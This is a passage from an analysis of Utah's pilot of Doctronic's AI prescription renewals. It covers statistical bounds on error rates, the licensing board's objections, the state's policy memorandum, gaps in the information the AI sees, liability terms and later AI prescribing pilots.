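If those 13 cases came from 600 renewals, the rate is 2.2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3.4%. With fewer renewals, both numbers would be higher. This result would pass a 5% limit and fail a 2% limit, so the state needs to choose the limit before it sees the result.

In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to full automation soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The pilot was still in its first phase in August.

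### The dispute with the medical board

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the agreement only after it was made. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter to the state (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They wanted the pilot "immediately suspended", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. They objected that automatic renewal is risky for drugs with side effects or interactions. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, they also argued that the board is best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care.

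The state refused the next day. Its officials said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the office could cancel the pilot at any time, and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the agreement rates with them, and the two sides later set up a working group.

Physician approval of each renewal is a good reason not to stop the first phase. It provides little evidence that the later phases are safe, because they reduce the review that protects patients in the first phase, and patients may not be safe when physicians read only one renewal in ten.

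The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued two weeks later, was more cautious. The office accepted that the safety of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because nobody knows how the people who choose the service differ from other patients. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic.

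### What 250 patients can show

Suppose physicians had found no errors at all. By the formula for rare failures, different parts of the pilot would give these 95% upper bounds on the error rate:

| Evidence, with no errors | Cases | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 250 | 1.2% |
| First and second phases | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| Both phases, for a drug that 2% of patients take | 25 | 11% |
| One month of 10% sampling at the 2026 volume | 7 | 35% |

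The last row follows from the volume of renewals. There were fewer than 600 in nine months, an average of at most 67 a month, so auditing 5–10% means reading between three and seven cases a month. Precision depends on the number of audits rather than the percentage, so the state could instead require a minimum number each month. At a few dozen renewals a month, physicians could continue to read all of them. If the service grew to 20,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 1,000 cases, as many as the insurer in the running example audits.

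These bounds also assume that reviewers notice every error. If automation bias leads them to miss 30% of errors, the first-phase bound rises from 1.2% to 1.7%.

### The pilot and the six premises

The pilot measures roughly the right rate for premise 1, which concerns errors in unreviewed cases. The 91% and 97% are shares of the renewals the AI recommended, which are the ones that would later go out without prior review. But physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered, so they could agree with the AI when both were wrong. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney diagnosis, for example, the physician would miss it too.

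In a passage that Nonalgorithmic quotes, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* say they found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and warn that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The state's memorandum lists the same kinds of missing information. To measure the resulting errors, reviewers would need the complete medical records of a random sample of patients.

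The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reasonably replies that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. In many practices, a covering clinician approves requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own records. But the office also notes that a pharmacist meets the patient and may remember them, and that missing information matters most for chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats. The office cites no error rate for ordinary renewals, so the comparison remains a matter of judgement.

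Premise 2, that an average is acceptable for everyone affected, has little support so far. With about 190 drugs and 1,250 patients, the first two phases would average fewer than seven patients per drug. The risk is also likely to be uneven across patients. The estimated 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider stand to gain the most from easy renewals, but they are also the least likely to have a doctor who would notice a mistake.

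The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that it document why any patient declines both. The office rejected a strict requirement because that would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

The pilot's evidence supports premise 3, that new cases resemble the tested ones, better than the 99.2% does, because it comes from real renewals in Utah, whereas the 99.2% came from another kind of care. But the system may change. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, in response to the 31% of non-approvals that physicians found too cautious. The company also hopes to add drugs, possibly including injectable ones. Either change would make the system approve requests that the old version escalated, so agreement rates measured under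 the old version would no longer apply. The physicians would need to review a fresh sample before the new version ran on its own.

The staged design is strongest on premise 4, which requires that cases remain similar after review ends. Physicians would still read every renewal in the second phase, so they could see how patients behave once approval is immediate. A patient might learn, for example, that reporting a side effect delays her pills. Late review can also prevent harm, because a physician who finds a mistake within days can stop the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply. In the third phase, random checks continue, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. Few systems in the conformal literature include anything comparable.

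The state handles severe errors (premise 5) mainly by restricting what the AI may do. It excludes controlled substances and injectables, which prevents some dangerous mistakes without requiring an estimate of how often they would occur. During the first months, physicians also rated their disagreements with the AI by risk, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). But if one renewal in 10,000 caused serious harm, a sample of 1,250 patients would have an 88% chance of including no such case.

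The restrictions are also looser than the state describes. According to the memorandum, the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The memorandum also proposes blood tests for patients on three blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

Premise 6 concerns what patients lose when nobody reads a routine renewal. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. The pilot keeps some opportunity to catch such changes by requiring patients to see a clinician at regular intervals. Making patients wait can also harm them. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed, and Doctronic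 attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Neither figure shows how many deaths this service would prevent, and after three months the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Responsibility is less clear than in an ordinary renewal. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and the company carries malpractice insurance. But the company's published terms denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed deleting the denial of liability and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

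In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots, covering acne prescriptions, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne system, from Nolla Health, writes a patient's first prescription and also has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Unlike a renewal, a first prescription doesn't start from a drug that a clinician already chose for the patient.
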